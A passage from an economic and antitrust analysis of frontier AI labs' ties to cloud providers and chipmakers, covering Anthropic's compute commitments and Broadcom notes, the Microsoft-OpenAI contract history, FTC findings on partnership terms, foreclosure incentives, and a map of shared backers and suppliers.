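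| Google and other TPU providers | $125 billion to $150 billion, an estimate | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Terms undisclosed |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | It pays for capacity delivered and accepted |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | It can leave only if Lambda misses certain obligations |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | No fixed dollar commitment |

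The guaranteed minimums for the three clouds add up to $276.2 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays this money only as the capacity arrives, so it doesn't pay for machines Google hasn't built, though it must pay for available machines even if it doesn't use them. The supplier still has to finance construction and can lose money if its costs run over. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) sets this risk against the view that infrastructure firms are the "biggest guaranteed winners".

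Press reports don't always separate minimum commitments from forecasts. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* cited a report that put the commitment far above the minimum later disclosed. The difference may be TPU capacity that Anthropic lists only as an estimate.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

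### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom prepares Google's TPU designs for fabrication and leases equipment to Anthropic. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept notes in place of up to $42 billion of the rent. Rijo found a clause in the filed contracts stating that "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash". The $42 billion would cover about a third of a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

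The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. After five years, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom could supply chips, take a note as rent and end up with equity. Anthropic said it did not expect to issue any notes before its stock-market listing.

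Outside lenders pay for much of the equipment. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, so Anthropic doesn't carry the loan on its books. One such company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026) reported that banks and investors announced another arrangement in October, worth $63 billion, to buy Broadcom equipment for Anthropic.

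When Anthropic's bankers offered $4.6 billion of notes without a Broadcom guarantee, some lenders declined because Anthropic hadn't given them detailed figures, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. With a guarantee, lenders rely largely on Broadcom's credit, and Broadcom takes on the risk that its own customer can't pay. Zinner (2026) observed in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom's share purchase in November added to that exposure.

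### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has similar arrangements, but it is private, so most of what outsiders know comes from announcements and press reports. By October 2025 it had announced a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, 10 gigawatts of computing capacity from Nvidia and six gigawatts from AMD, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Gigawatts measure the electrical power the machines draw. Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom is developing custom chips with OpenAI in another 10-gigawatt programme.

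By May 2026, OpenAI had also raised its commitment to Amazon's cloud by $100 billion. It expected to spend about $45 billion on servers that year, mostly with Microsoft. The Nvidia and AMD announcements are targets for capacity, not sums owed. OpenAI's deals have no published exit terms, so they can't be sorted into minimums and estimates as Anthropic's can.

The cloud suppliers depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. The two labs accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion of future business that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had under contract in the spring, according to The Decoder.

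### Why it is hard to leave a supplier

Take-or-pay terms put competing suppliers at a disadvantage. Suppose Anthropic owes Amazon $11 billion for a year's capacity, and another cloud offers to do $1 billion of that work for $700 million. If Anthropic moves the work, it still owes Amazon the full $11 billion, so switching adds $700 million to its bill instead of saving $300 million. (The real Amazon contract sets a total for the whole term, so Anthropic could make up a shortfall later.) The disadvantage matters only when a lab needs less than it has promised to buy. Anthropic currently has more demand than it can serve, so for now the minimums probably affect where it expands more than where it cuts.

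Software also ties a lab to its suppliers. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and engineers tune the code to one chip family's memory, networking and programming tools. Code that runs well on Google's TPUs may run badly on Nvidia's graphics processors until someone rewrites it. Anthropic has built software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. That makes it easier for Anthropic to switch suppliers, but a smaller lab would struggle to maintain code for all four companies' chips.

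The shortage of machines may currently be the strongest tie between labs and their suppliers. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand outran those purchases in the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts. That spending was the largest reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A lab that left a supplier early would have to buy replacement capacity on the same expensive terms. New labs face those terms from the start, while established labs are already arranging deliveries for 2028 to 2031.

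### Buying from everyone

A lab can protect itself against a supplier's failure by using several suppliers, but it may then share more of them with its rivals. Suppose two labs each rent all their computing from a different cloud. There are two supply ties, and a failure at one cloud cripples one lab without affecting the other. If both labs instead divide their work equally among the same four clouds, there are eight ties, and a failure at one cloud removes a quarter of each lab's capacity.

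Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, counting investments and supply contracts separately. Akamai, one of the smaller suppliers, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. But different suppliers can rent out the same chips. By Tom's Hardware's figures, TPUs from Google, Broadcom and other providers make up slightly more than half the value of the deals named in the October filing. A problem with Google's chip designs would therefore affect several contracts that look separate.

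Anthropic is also trying to rely less on clouds that sell competing models. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the buildings, power and data-centre operations, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. This gives more of the business to Broadcom, which has no frontier model of its own but also works for OpenAI.

### Could a supplier favour the labs it part-owns?

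A supplier can harm a lab by refusing to sell to it, delivering late or charging it more than others pay. Economists call this foreclosure when it shuts a competitor out of an input or a market. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to labs and owns shares in several of them, so it matters whether it could favour those labs and whether it would make money by doing so.

Nvidia has some ability to favour some labs over others, particularly when chips are scarce and it must decide whose orders to fill first. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish favouritism from an ordinary queue. But this ability is limited because labs can use other chips or rent Nvidia's from clouds that have already bought them. Anthropic, for example, gets Nvidia processors through SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda.

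Whether Nvidia would profit from withholding chips from a rival of a lab it partly owns depends on how scarce the chips are. Suppose Nvidia earns $600 million on $1 billion of chips. It owns 4% of lab A, roughly its estimated stake in OpenAI, and none of lab B. If B goes without chips, A earns an extra $400 million. (All of these figures are invented except the 4%.) Nvidia's share of that gain is 4%, or $16 million.

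- If Nvidia has enough chips for both labs, refusing B costs it $600 million in profit and gains it $16 million. It would lose money even if it owned all of A.
- If it has only one batch, it earns $600 million whichever lab buys. Favouring A then gains it $16 million, unless B offers at least 1.6% more for the chips.

Nvidia's gain would be only $3.6 million with the 0.91% of Anthropic it bought in November. A small stake therefore gives Nvidia only a weak reason to favour a lab, and only during a shortage. Nvidia also has a reason to keep supplying the other labs, because a lab that can't get Nvidia's chips will adapt its software to another company's.

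US monopolisation law would do little to stop Nvidia from favouring some customers over others when doing so is profitable. Jing explains that since the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision in 2004, a plaintiff has had to show that a monopolist gave up profitable sales solely to harm competitors. In a shortage, Nvidia could favour one customer over another without giving up any sales.

Jing found no public evidence that Nvidia had favoured the labs it part-owns. Anthropic's later disclosures add warnings, for example that Broadcom's dual role creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect access to computing power, but these warnings aren't evidence that this has happened. Chip allocation is private, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring. A better test would compare delivery dates and prices for similar orders from labs Nvidia part-owns and labs it doesn't.

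Google has more to gain from holding back a rival because it owns all of Gemini. Suppose that restricting Anthropic's capacity cut Anthropic's profit by $100 and raised Gemini's by $40. Google would gain the $40 but lose $13.40 through its 13.4% stake in Anthropic, plus whatever it would have earned on the capacity. The stake therefore weakens Google's reason to restrict Anthropic's capacity as well as its reason to compete with Anthropic.

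Foreclosure can also hurt suppliers. Jing argues that clouds that can both invest in labs and supply them may shut out smaller ones such as CoreWeave, which can't afford such investments. Anthropic's contracts with Nscale, Lambda and Akamai suggest that smaller providers can still win large orders, at least while the big clouds can't meet all the demand.

### SpaceX: renting from a rival

SpaceX develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude, and in 2026 it became one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. The first agreement was for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. Further agreements raised the maximum total to $84.5 billion by September and $120.5 billion by October. Once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month.

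SpaceX told investors it had enough capacity for both its own models and these contracts, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. If so, renting machines to Anthropic does Grok little harm, because SpaceX doesn't need them and another lab might rent them if Anthropic didn't.

Jing raises two opposing concerns. SpaceX could use its position against Anthropic by degrading the service or raising the price at a critical moment. Or it could compete less hard, because Anthropic's success brings it revenue. The second concern is plausible given the money involved, since Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. But SpaceX probably wouldn't lose any rent at the moment by taking a few customers from Claude, because Anthropic has other uses for the machines.

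Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, which gives each some power over the other. While computing capacity is scarce, SpaceX could probably find another tenant in that time more easily than Anthropic could replace $3.1 billion a month of Nvidia processors. In a glut, Anthropic would have the advantage. Anthropic kept enlarging the deal despite the risk of cancellation, which could mean that it trusts SpaceX or that it had few alternatives.

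### If one lab's revenue fell

If demand for Claude dropped sharply, Anthropic would first stop buying expensive short-term capacity, and could then give SpaceX notice. That would hurt SpaceX badly even if Anthropic remained solvent. Anthropic's guaranteed payments to the cloud providers and Broadcom would be in doubt only if it ran short of money. Broadcom would also have to honour its guarantees to lenders.

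The size of the loss would vary a great deal between suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each commitment with the supplier's whole revenue:

| Supplier | Yearly value of Anthropic's commitment, as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

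Amazon is last in the table, but it has far more to lose as a shareholder than as a supplier. Its shares and notes represented about $289 billion of Anthropic stock at the offering price. If the share price halved, Amazon would lose about $144 billion on paper, whereas losing the entire cloud contract would cost it about $11 billion of revenue a year. Broadcom, by contrast, has much more at stake in sales than in shares.

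Falling revenue could also cut off some of Anthropic's funding when it is most needed. Google's offer of further financing, which fell from $20 billion to $10 billion after its November share purchase, depends on performance targets. Certain defaults would make a large part of Anthropic's lease obligations due immediately and limit its use of the Broadcom notes to pay them.

Problems can also start with the suppliers, some of which borrow to buy chips and build data centres. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if suppliers could no longer get this financing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Lenders who lost money on chips for Anthropic might refuse to finance chips for OpenAI, even if OpenAI's business were healthy.

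The effects of a fall in demand for Claude would depend on its cause. If customers switched to ChatGPT, OpenAI would need more capacity, and suppliers could rent it the machines Anthropic had given up. Investors with stakes in both labs would recover some of their losses. If businesses decided that AI in general wasn't worth its price, both labs would shrink and nobody would want the spare machines. Sharma argues that cross-holdings could turn such a correction from a sector problem into a wider financial one. Selling the shares would remove part of that risk, but Broadcom's guarantees and SpaceX's dependence on one customer would remain.

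The main reply is that Anthropic has plenty of cash and real customers. Hindustan Times reported that it held $131.7 billion at the end of June, and Zinner put its proceeds from the November share sales at about $117 billion. Its commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom average about $67 billion a year over their terms. Anthropic could pay that from its June cash and the share proceeds for more than three years with no revenue, ignoring its other costs and any other change in its cash since June. In October its sales were running at $81 billion a year. In the first half of 2026 it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. About 11,900 customers now spend at least $100,000 a year. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, made a similar case for the industry in October 2025, writing that AI spending had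 stronger capital behind it and clearer ways to make money than the dot-com boom.

These figures make a sudden default unlikely. They are weaker evidence about later years, because payments will rise as more capacity arrives, and the average leaves out Nscale, Lambda and several other suppliers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has already slowed from about 140% to 47%. Early in 2026, before the share sale, Amodei said that a lab would go bankrupt if it bought capacity for tenfold yearly growth and grew fivefold. Aliaga also cautioned that nobody knows how long the equipment will stay useful.

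Anthropic's cash also protects some partners better than others. It makes Anthropic more likely to pay its cloud providers and Broadcom, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from cancelling SpaceX's contract, or investors from deciding that Amazon's shares are worth half as much.

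## Exclusive rights, information and sales channels

When a cloud provider invests in a lab, the contract usually covers more than shares and computing capacity. It may limit where the lab can sell its models, let the investor use the lab's technology, or require the lab to share its sales figures. Some of these terms bind the lab from the day it signs, while others only give the investor an opportunity that it may not have used.

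### What the FTC collected

Most of the evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google, or $24.3 billion in total.

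The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked the companies for their partnership contracts and the reasons behind them, and for evidence of each company's influence over its partner's products, prices and staffing. It also asked for senior managers' analyses of competition, documents about exclusivity, and anything the companies had given other governments on these subjects. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, draws on what the companies supplied up to September 2024.

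Because the staff could read contracts and internal memos, they found terms that the companies had never announced. But they had to protect trade secrets, so they redacted many names and often attributed a right only to "at least one" partnership. A reader can't tell whether one partnership includes all the rights or each includes a few. The staff also took no evidence from rival labs or clouds, did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally, and warned that their findings might not apply to other partnerships. Their evidence predates the large supply contracts that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

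Two commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, supported only part of the report. Holyoak (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She formally dissented only from the fifth section, in which the staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition, so her dissent leaves their account of the contract terms largely unchallenged. She also suggested studying whether contracts between these companies include design requirements that restrict free speech. Ferguson wrote his own partial dissent, and each commissioner joined the other's statement.

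### Exclusivity and parity

An exclusive contract with a cloud provider can prevent a lab from renting machines elsewhere, from selling its models through other clouds, or both. A right of first refusal to supply the machines is weaker, because the lab can rent elsewhere if the provider declines.

Parity terms require a lab to treat its partner's cloud no worse than its other sales channels, including its own direct service. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract direct customers by offering them substantially better models. One cloud provider wrote that it had sought parity on release dates, features, prices, sales commissions and marketing.

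A price-parity term could cost a lab a lot of money. If a lab sells $10 of usage through a cloud that keeps 16% as a fee, the lab receives $8.40. Selling the same usage directly for $9 would leave both the lab and the customer better off (ignoring the cost of finding the customer), but the price-parity term would prevent it.

These terms bind a lab even if its partner does nothing further. But the staff did not identify any launch that a lab had delayed or discount it had withheld because of them. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI provide better evidence, because the companies announced each change and outsiders could see what OpenAI did next.

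### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In an internal email that came out in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described one motive for investing. His "worst case scenario", as Sharma quotes it, was that OpenAI would leave Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for Amazon's.

| From | Supplying OpenAI with computing | Selling and using its technology |
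|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | Azure runs OpenAI's research and products |
| Early 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft's exclusive rights continue |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up first refusal; OpenAI promises to buy $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft has exclusive access until OpenAI reaches AGI |
| April 2026 | Microsoft is the "primary" cloud partner | Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive; OpenAI can sell through any cloud |

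AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The October 2025 terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, so OpenAI could not end Microsoft's exclusivity by declaration alone. Until the panel verified such a claim, products that developers reach through OpenAI's programming interface had to run on Azure, except those for US national security customers. Other products could run on any cloud.

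OpenAI bought computing capacity from more suppliers as Microsoft's supply rights weakened. It signed its $300 billion partnership with Oracle after Microsoft's exclusivity ended. After Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon and later expanded it by $100 billion. This suggests that the old terms restricted OpenAI, though its needs were also growing so fast that Microsoft may have been glad to let others build some of the capacity.

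There is more direct evidence that exclusive selling rights held OpenAI back. In an April 2026 memo, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited its reach among business customers, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Amazon had invested in OpenAI that February, and the accompanying partnership made Amazon's cloud the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, an OpenAI platform for businesses. The new terms with Microsoft in April ended the earlier exclusivity and removed the legal risk that the Amazon deal had created, as index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal* reported.

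In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a cap. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, pointed out that these payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so reaching AGI would not end them. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. The drop may mean that investors valued the exclusivity more than what replaced it, though one day's price move is weak evidence.

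Microsoft also kept a head start on OpenAI's products. Microsoft (2026) announced that Azure will get them before other clouds do, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the features they need. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* has the same wording, but some press accounts changed "and" to "or". With "or", OpenAI could launch elsewhere first whenever Azure lacked a necessary feature. Read literally, "and" requires that Microsoft also decline to add the feature. The announced terms don't specify the length of the head start, so it could be an hour or several months.

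### Licences to a lab's technology

A licence lets the partner use what the lab has built. FTC staff found that more than one partnership gave the cloud provider access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with a right to test or sell it. At least one cloud provider could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. At least one partnership also let employees of one company work inside the other. A respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

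Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept rights to model architectures, model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), and the code for running and fine-tuning models. The agreement treated research methods separately. When the licence became non-exclusive in 2026, OpenAI could license the same technology to others, but this change did not by itself reduce what Microsoft could use.

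Such a licence gives a partner a strong bargaining position, because the partner could carry on without the lab. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of what would happen if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." He didn't need to make a threat for OpenAI to take that into account in a negotiation. Still, OpenAI obtained looser terms from Microsoft in 2026, so the licence evidently did not let Microsoft dictate the terms.

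Licences can also change how much the partner invests in its own models. Executives at one cloud provider agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a lab. If they acted on that view, the partnership meant one fewer independent effort to build frontier models. At least one provider instead saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete, in which case the licence would help create a rival to the lab. All three providers now sell their own models, so any decision to hold back was either partial or temporary.

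### Consultation and board seats

Consultation rights let a partner give its opinion before the lab acts. In at least one partnership, the cloud provider's executives could consult with or advise the lab, and in at least one, the lab had to give advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff found that the providers used such rights to different degrees, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a lab's daily operations.

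A board observer can attend meetings but has no vote. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. FTC staff noted that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to hold regular meetings with its stakeholders. Earlier, the investor Reid Hoffman had served on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years.

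The best public evidence of a partner trying to steer a lab comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Nadella and other Microsoft executives gave their views on who should sit on the board, according to trial documents and press accounts that Sharma cites. Sharma, who wants antitrust authorities to break up these ties, calls this unusual for a passive minority investor.

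Microsoft had no representative on OpenAI's board when the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and it got its observer seat only afterwards. Its influence must have come from elsewhere, most likely from supplying OpenAI's computing, holding a licence to its technology and publicly offering to hire Altman and his colleagues. If so, Microsoft may have lost little influence when it gave up the observer seat in 2024. The documents don't establish that Microsoft changed the makeup of the board, since most of OpenAI's staff were also threatening to leave unless Altman returned.

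### What a partner can see

Cloud providers learn about a lab from what it must tell them under contract and from running the service through which customers use the lab's models.

At least one contract explicitly required a lab to share financial and performance information. At least one cloud provider could see how many customers were using its partner's own programming interface, and one saw weekly revenue trends. Another document described a partnership as a multi-year "crystal ball" into future AI infrastructure needs. Knowing those needs helps a cloud provider decide where to build data centres and what chips to design. The lab may also get hardware that suits its models.

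Hosting models also gives cloud providers information about developers outside their partnerships. All three providers run catalogues where customers can rent models from many developers, and Microsoft said in 2024 that Azure's had nearly 1,700. The provider can see which models customers choose and how much they use them. If customers kept choosing a rival's small, cheap model for customer service, for example, the provider could build a similar one or decide that competing wasn't worth the money.

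FTC staff found that at least one provider compared how much its own models and other developers' models were used, and used the results in business decisions. This is evidence that the information changed the provider's behaviour, but not that it changed the lab's. One respondent described a risk that cloud providers would "clone" their partners' research, but the staff did not report a case of this. The staff also left open whether providers had changed their own models in response to what they saw. A good test would compare the dates when a provider received usage data with the dates when it approved new models.

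### Selling through the clouds

EconoTimes reported that the share of Anthropic's revenue from cloud marketplaces rose to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, then fell to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, so it must have dropped to roughly 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales still grew in dollars, from about $2.2 billion in all of 2025 to nearly $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

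Selling through the marketplaces is expensive. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the clouds kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. The cost may have risen since. Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times. That increase equals about 35% of its marketplace sales for the period, although some of it may have gone to partners other than the three clouds.

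Anthropic gets access to customers who already have cloud accounts, and it told investors that no single organisation could easily match that reach. It also warned that relying on a few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest" and could affect its access to compute. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarised the risk as cloud providers favouring their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity.

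Amazon's fee and its stake both reduce its reason to do this. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, and Anthropic makes a profit of $40 on the sale (an invented figure). At the 2025 rate, Amazon keeps $16. Its 23.6% claim on Anthropic, counting unconverted notes, is worth another $9.44. Amazon would therefore gain by steering the customer to its own model only if it made more than $25.44 on that sale. It could well make more, but it would risk losing the customer, who can buy Claude from Google or Microsoft.

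No public evidence shows that a cloud provider has pushed Claude down its listings or priced it unfairly. The rapid growth in marketplace sales suggests that, so far, cloud providers have mostly wanted to sell it. There is some evidence that resale affects what labs do. One company told the FTC that a lab intended to put deployment on cloud platforms ahead of its own services, but FTC staff did not say whether the lab did so.

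Resale also affects who verifies customers. Anthropic told investors that customer verification varies between sales channels, which may limit its ability to keep malicious users out.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A large company can also obtain a start-up's people and technology without buying the start-up, by paying for a licence and hiring the founders and leading researchers. The start-up continues as a separate company, and the licence fee can repay its investors much as a sale would. FTC staff described the 2024 deals below from public reports because their study did not cover them. Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, came later.

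| Date | Hiring company | Start-up | What its chief executive did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection | Became head of Microsoft AI |
| June 2024 | Amazon | Adept | Became head of an Amazon AI unit |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | Became one of three leaders of work on Gemini |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | Joined Nvidia |

Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal. Such prices make sense if very few people can do the work, and companies that responded to the FTC believed that very few could. One wrote that "only a few groups in the world" understood how to train large language models. Losing a dozen leading researchers could therefore hurt a young lab more than losing an investor.

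Licence-and-hire deals have changed the start-ups more visibly than consultation or information rights have changed OpenAI or Anthropic. The people most able to build each start-up's next model now build models for a larger competitor. Such a deal can leave only one developer with a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, whereas a minority stake leaves two developers linked by ownership. It's hard to know how much competition was lost, because some of these start-ups might have run out of money anyway. Training costs were rising faster than a start-up could raise funds, and without a deal the researchers might still have ended up at the same large companies.

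Groq's licence to Nvidia is non-exclusive, so other chip companies could in principle license the same technology, but they would have to develop it without the senior engineers who left Groq for Nvidia.

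## Whether removing one firm would undo the concentration

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have ties to several frontier labs, but none controls the field. Removing one company could still greatly reduce the concentration among the rest. One way to test this is to list each lab's backers and suppliers, remove one company at a time, and see which labs still share a backer or supplier.

### Seven companies and five labs

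In this grid, E means the company owns shares in the lab or its parent, S means it supplies chips or computing capacity, and R means it resells the lab's models.

| Backer or supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | E, S, R | E, S, R | | | |
| Google | S, R | E, S, R | Own lab | E | S |
| Microsoft | E, S, R | E, S, R | | | |
| Nvidia | E, S | E, S | | E, S | S |
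| SpaceX | | S | | Own lab | |
| Broadcom | S | E, S | S | | |
| TSMC | S | E, S | S | S | S |

Amazon and Microsoft also train models, but columns for them would mostly show each company supplying itself. TSMC supplies the labs indirectly. It makes chips for designers such as Nvidia, and the labs buy or rent the finished machines.

Most of the marks in the grid come from stakes and contracts that the companies have disclosed. Others come from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Its data include a $10 billion contract for Google to provide Meta with cloud services, and OpenAI's sale of its models through Google's cloud. The grid probably misses some ties, especially resale, because the big cloud providers list models from many developers.

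### Removing one company at a time

Suppose that "removing" a company means it sells its shares in other companies' labs and stops supplying them and reselling their models. Its own lab, if it has one, carries on. The five labs make ten pairs, and this table counts how many pairs would still have at least one of the seven companies in common. (Google owns and supplies Gemini, so Gemini and Anthropic have Google in common.)

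| Company removed | All ties | All ties except TSMC's | Shareholdings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Amazon | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Google | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Nvidia | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| SpaceX | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Broadcom | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| TSMC | 10 | 10 | 5 |

If every tie counts, removing any one firm would still leave every pair of labs with a backer or supplier in common. This result is weak because TSMC alone links all five labs, and firms can share a supplier and still be rivals. If TSMC is excluded, only removing Google would separate any labs, leaving Gemini with no backer or supplier in common with xAI or Meta. Ties missing from the grid could only add to the number of backers and suppliers the labs share.

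Shareholdings link far fewer pairs of firms, only five of the ten, and none of those five includes Meta. If Google sold its stakes, three linked pairs would remain. Anthropic belongs to three of the original five, although that may be partly because it has had to disclose more about its owners than OpenAI has.

Removing two companies reduces the overlap far more. Without Google and Nvidia, and with TSMC still excluded, only four pairs would have a company in common. So the removal condition holds for any one company on this count, but two or three companies provide most of the overlap.

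The count also leaves out how firms would react. A lab that lost a supplier would look for another, and most large labs already work with that supplier's competitors. When Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI, OpenAI added Oracle and Amazon as suppliers.

Something close to the removal of one firm happened in 2025. Scale AI, which prepares training data, was supplying OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes as a potential chokepoint. Then Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, and the three labs began cutting their ties with it. All three are still at the frontier, so losing a shared supplier evidently didn't undo the concentration. But data preparation is much easier to replace than computing capacity, which Anthropic still rents from two of its competitors, Google and SpaceX.

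### Nvidia as a partial exception

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study of the industry's supply chain, reports that one company, which must be Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run models. *Pathways to AGI* goes further and calls Nvidia a sole supplier whose decisions limit the model designs that labs can realistically explore.

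Nvidia is not the sole supplier of chips for frontier AI. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Google designs its own chips for Gemini. But xAI and Meta appear to depend on Nvidia much more. In late 2024, xAI's main training system ran on 100,000 Nvidia processors.

If Nvidia's chips disappeared, Google would probably lose least. Other chipmakers couldn't quickly replace 86% of the supply, so smaller labs would have to bid against OpenAI and Anthropic for what remained. Removing Nvidia would change who can reach the frontier, and by that standard it is an exception to the removal condition. But it would increase concentration, because fewer labs would be left. Other interventions, such as requiring Nvidia to sell to everyone on equal terms, might reduce it.

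### What the grid can't show

The grid uses the same E for Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's 0.09% stake. It also uses the same S for Google's $10 billion contract with Meta and Google's contract with Anthropic, which is worth more than ten times as much.

Some ties that look separate would fail together. In a funding announcement carried by the Singaporean state investor GIC, Anthropic described agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Google and Broadcom are listed separately, but losing either would put the same five gigawatts at risk. The news site Forkast describes Anthropic's suppliers as a portfolio built so that no single failure can halt its service, but one of those suppliers, a Norwegian data-centre company with a six-year, $10 billion contract, uses Nvidia processors, so trouble at Nvidia would affect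 it too.

A larger map has the same weakness. After filtering, the network that Cen and colleagues built has 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 links. Google has the most ties, followed by Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI ranks first on PageRank, which gives extra weight to ties with well-connected organisations, while Nvidia can reach the most organisations within two steps down the supply chain. No company leads on every measure, which fits the idea of a field without a single centre. Within chips and computing, though, Nvidia has links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, while AMD, in second place, has 48.

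These figures count the ties that public documents report each month, so a company that issues many press releases looks more central than one that quietly signs a few enormous contracts. The searches also started from 36 model developers, which favours companies close to them. The extraction seems sound. When the researchers tried to check 50 relationships by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had the wrong status, and four could no longer be checked.

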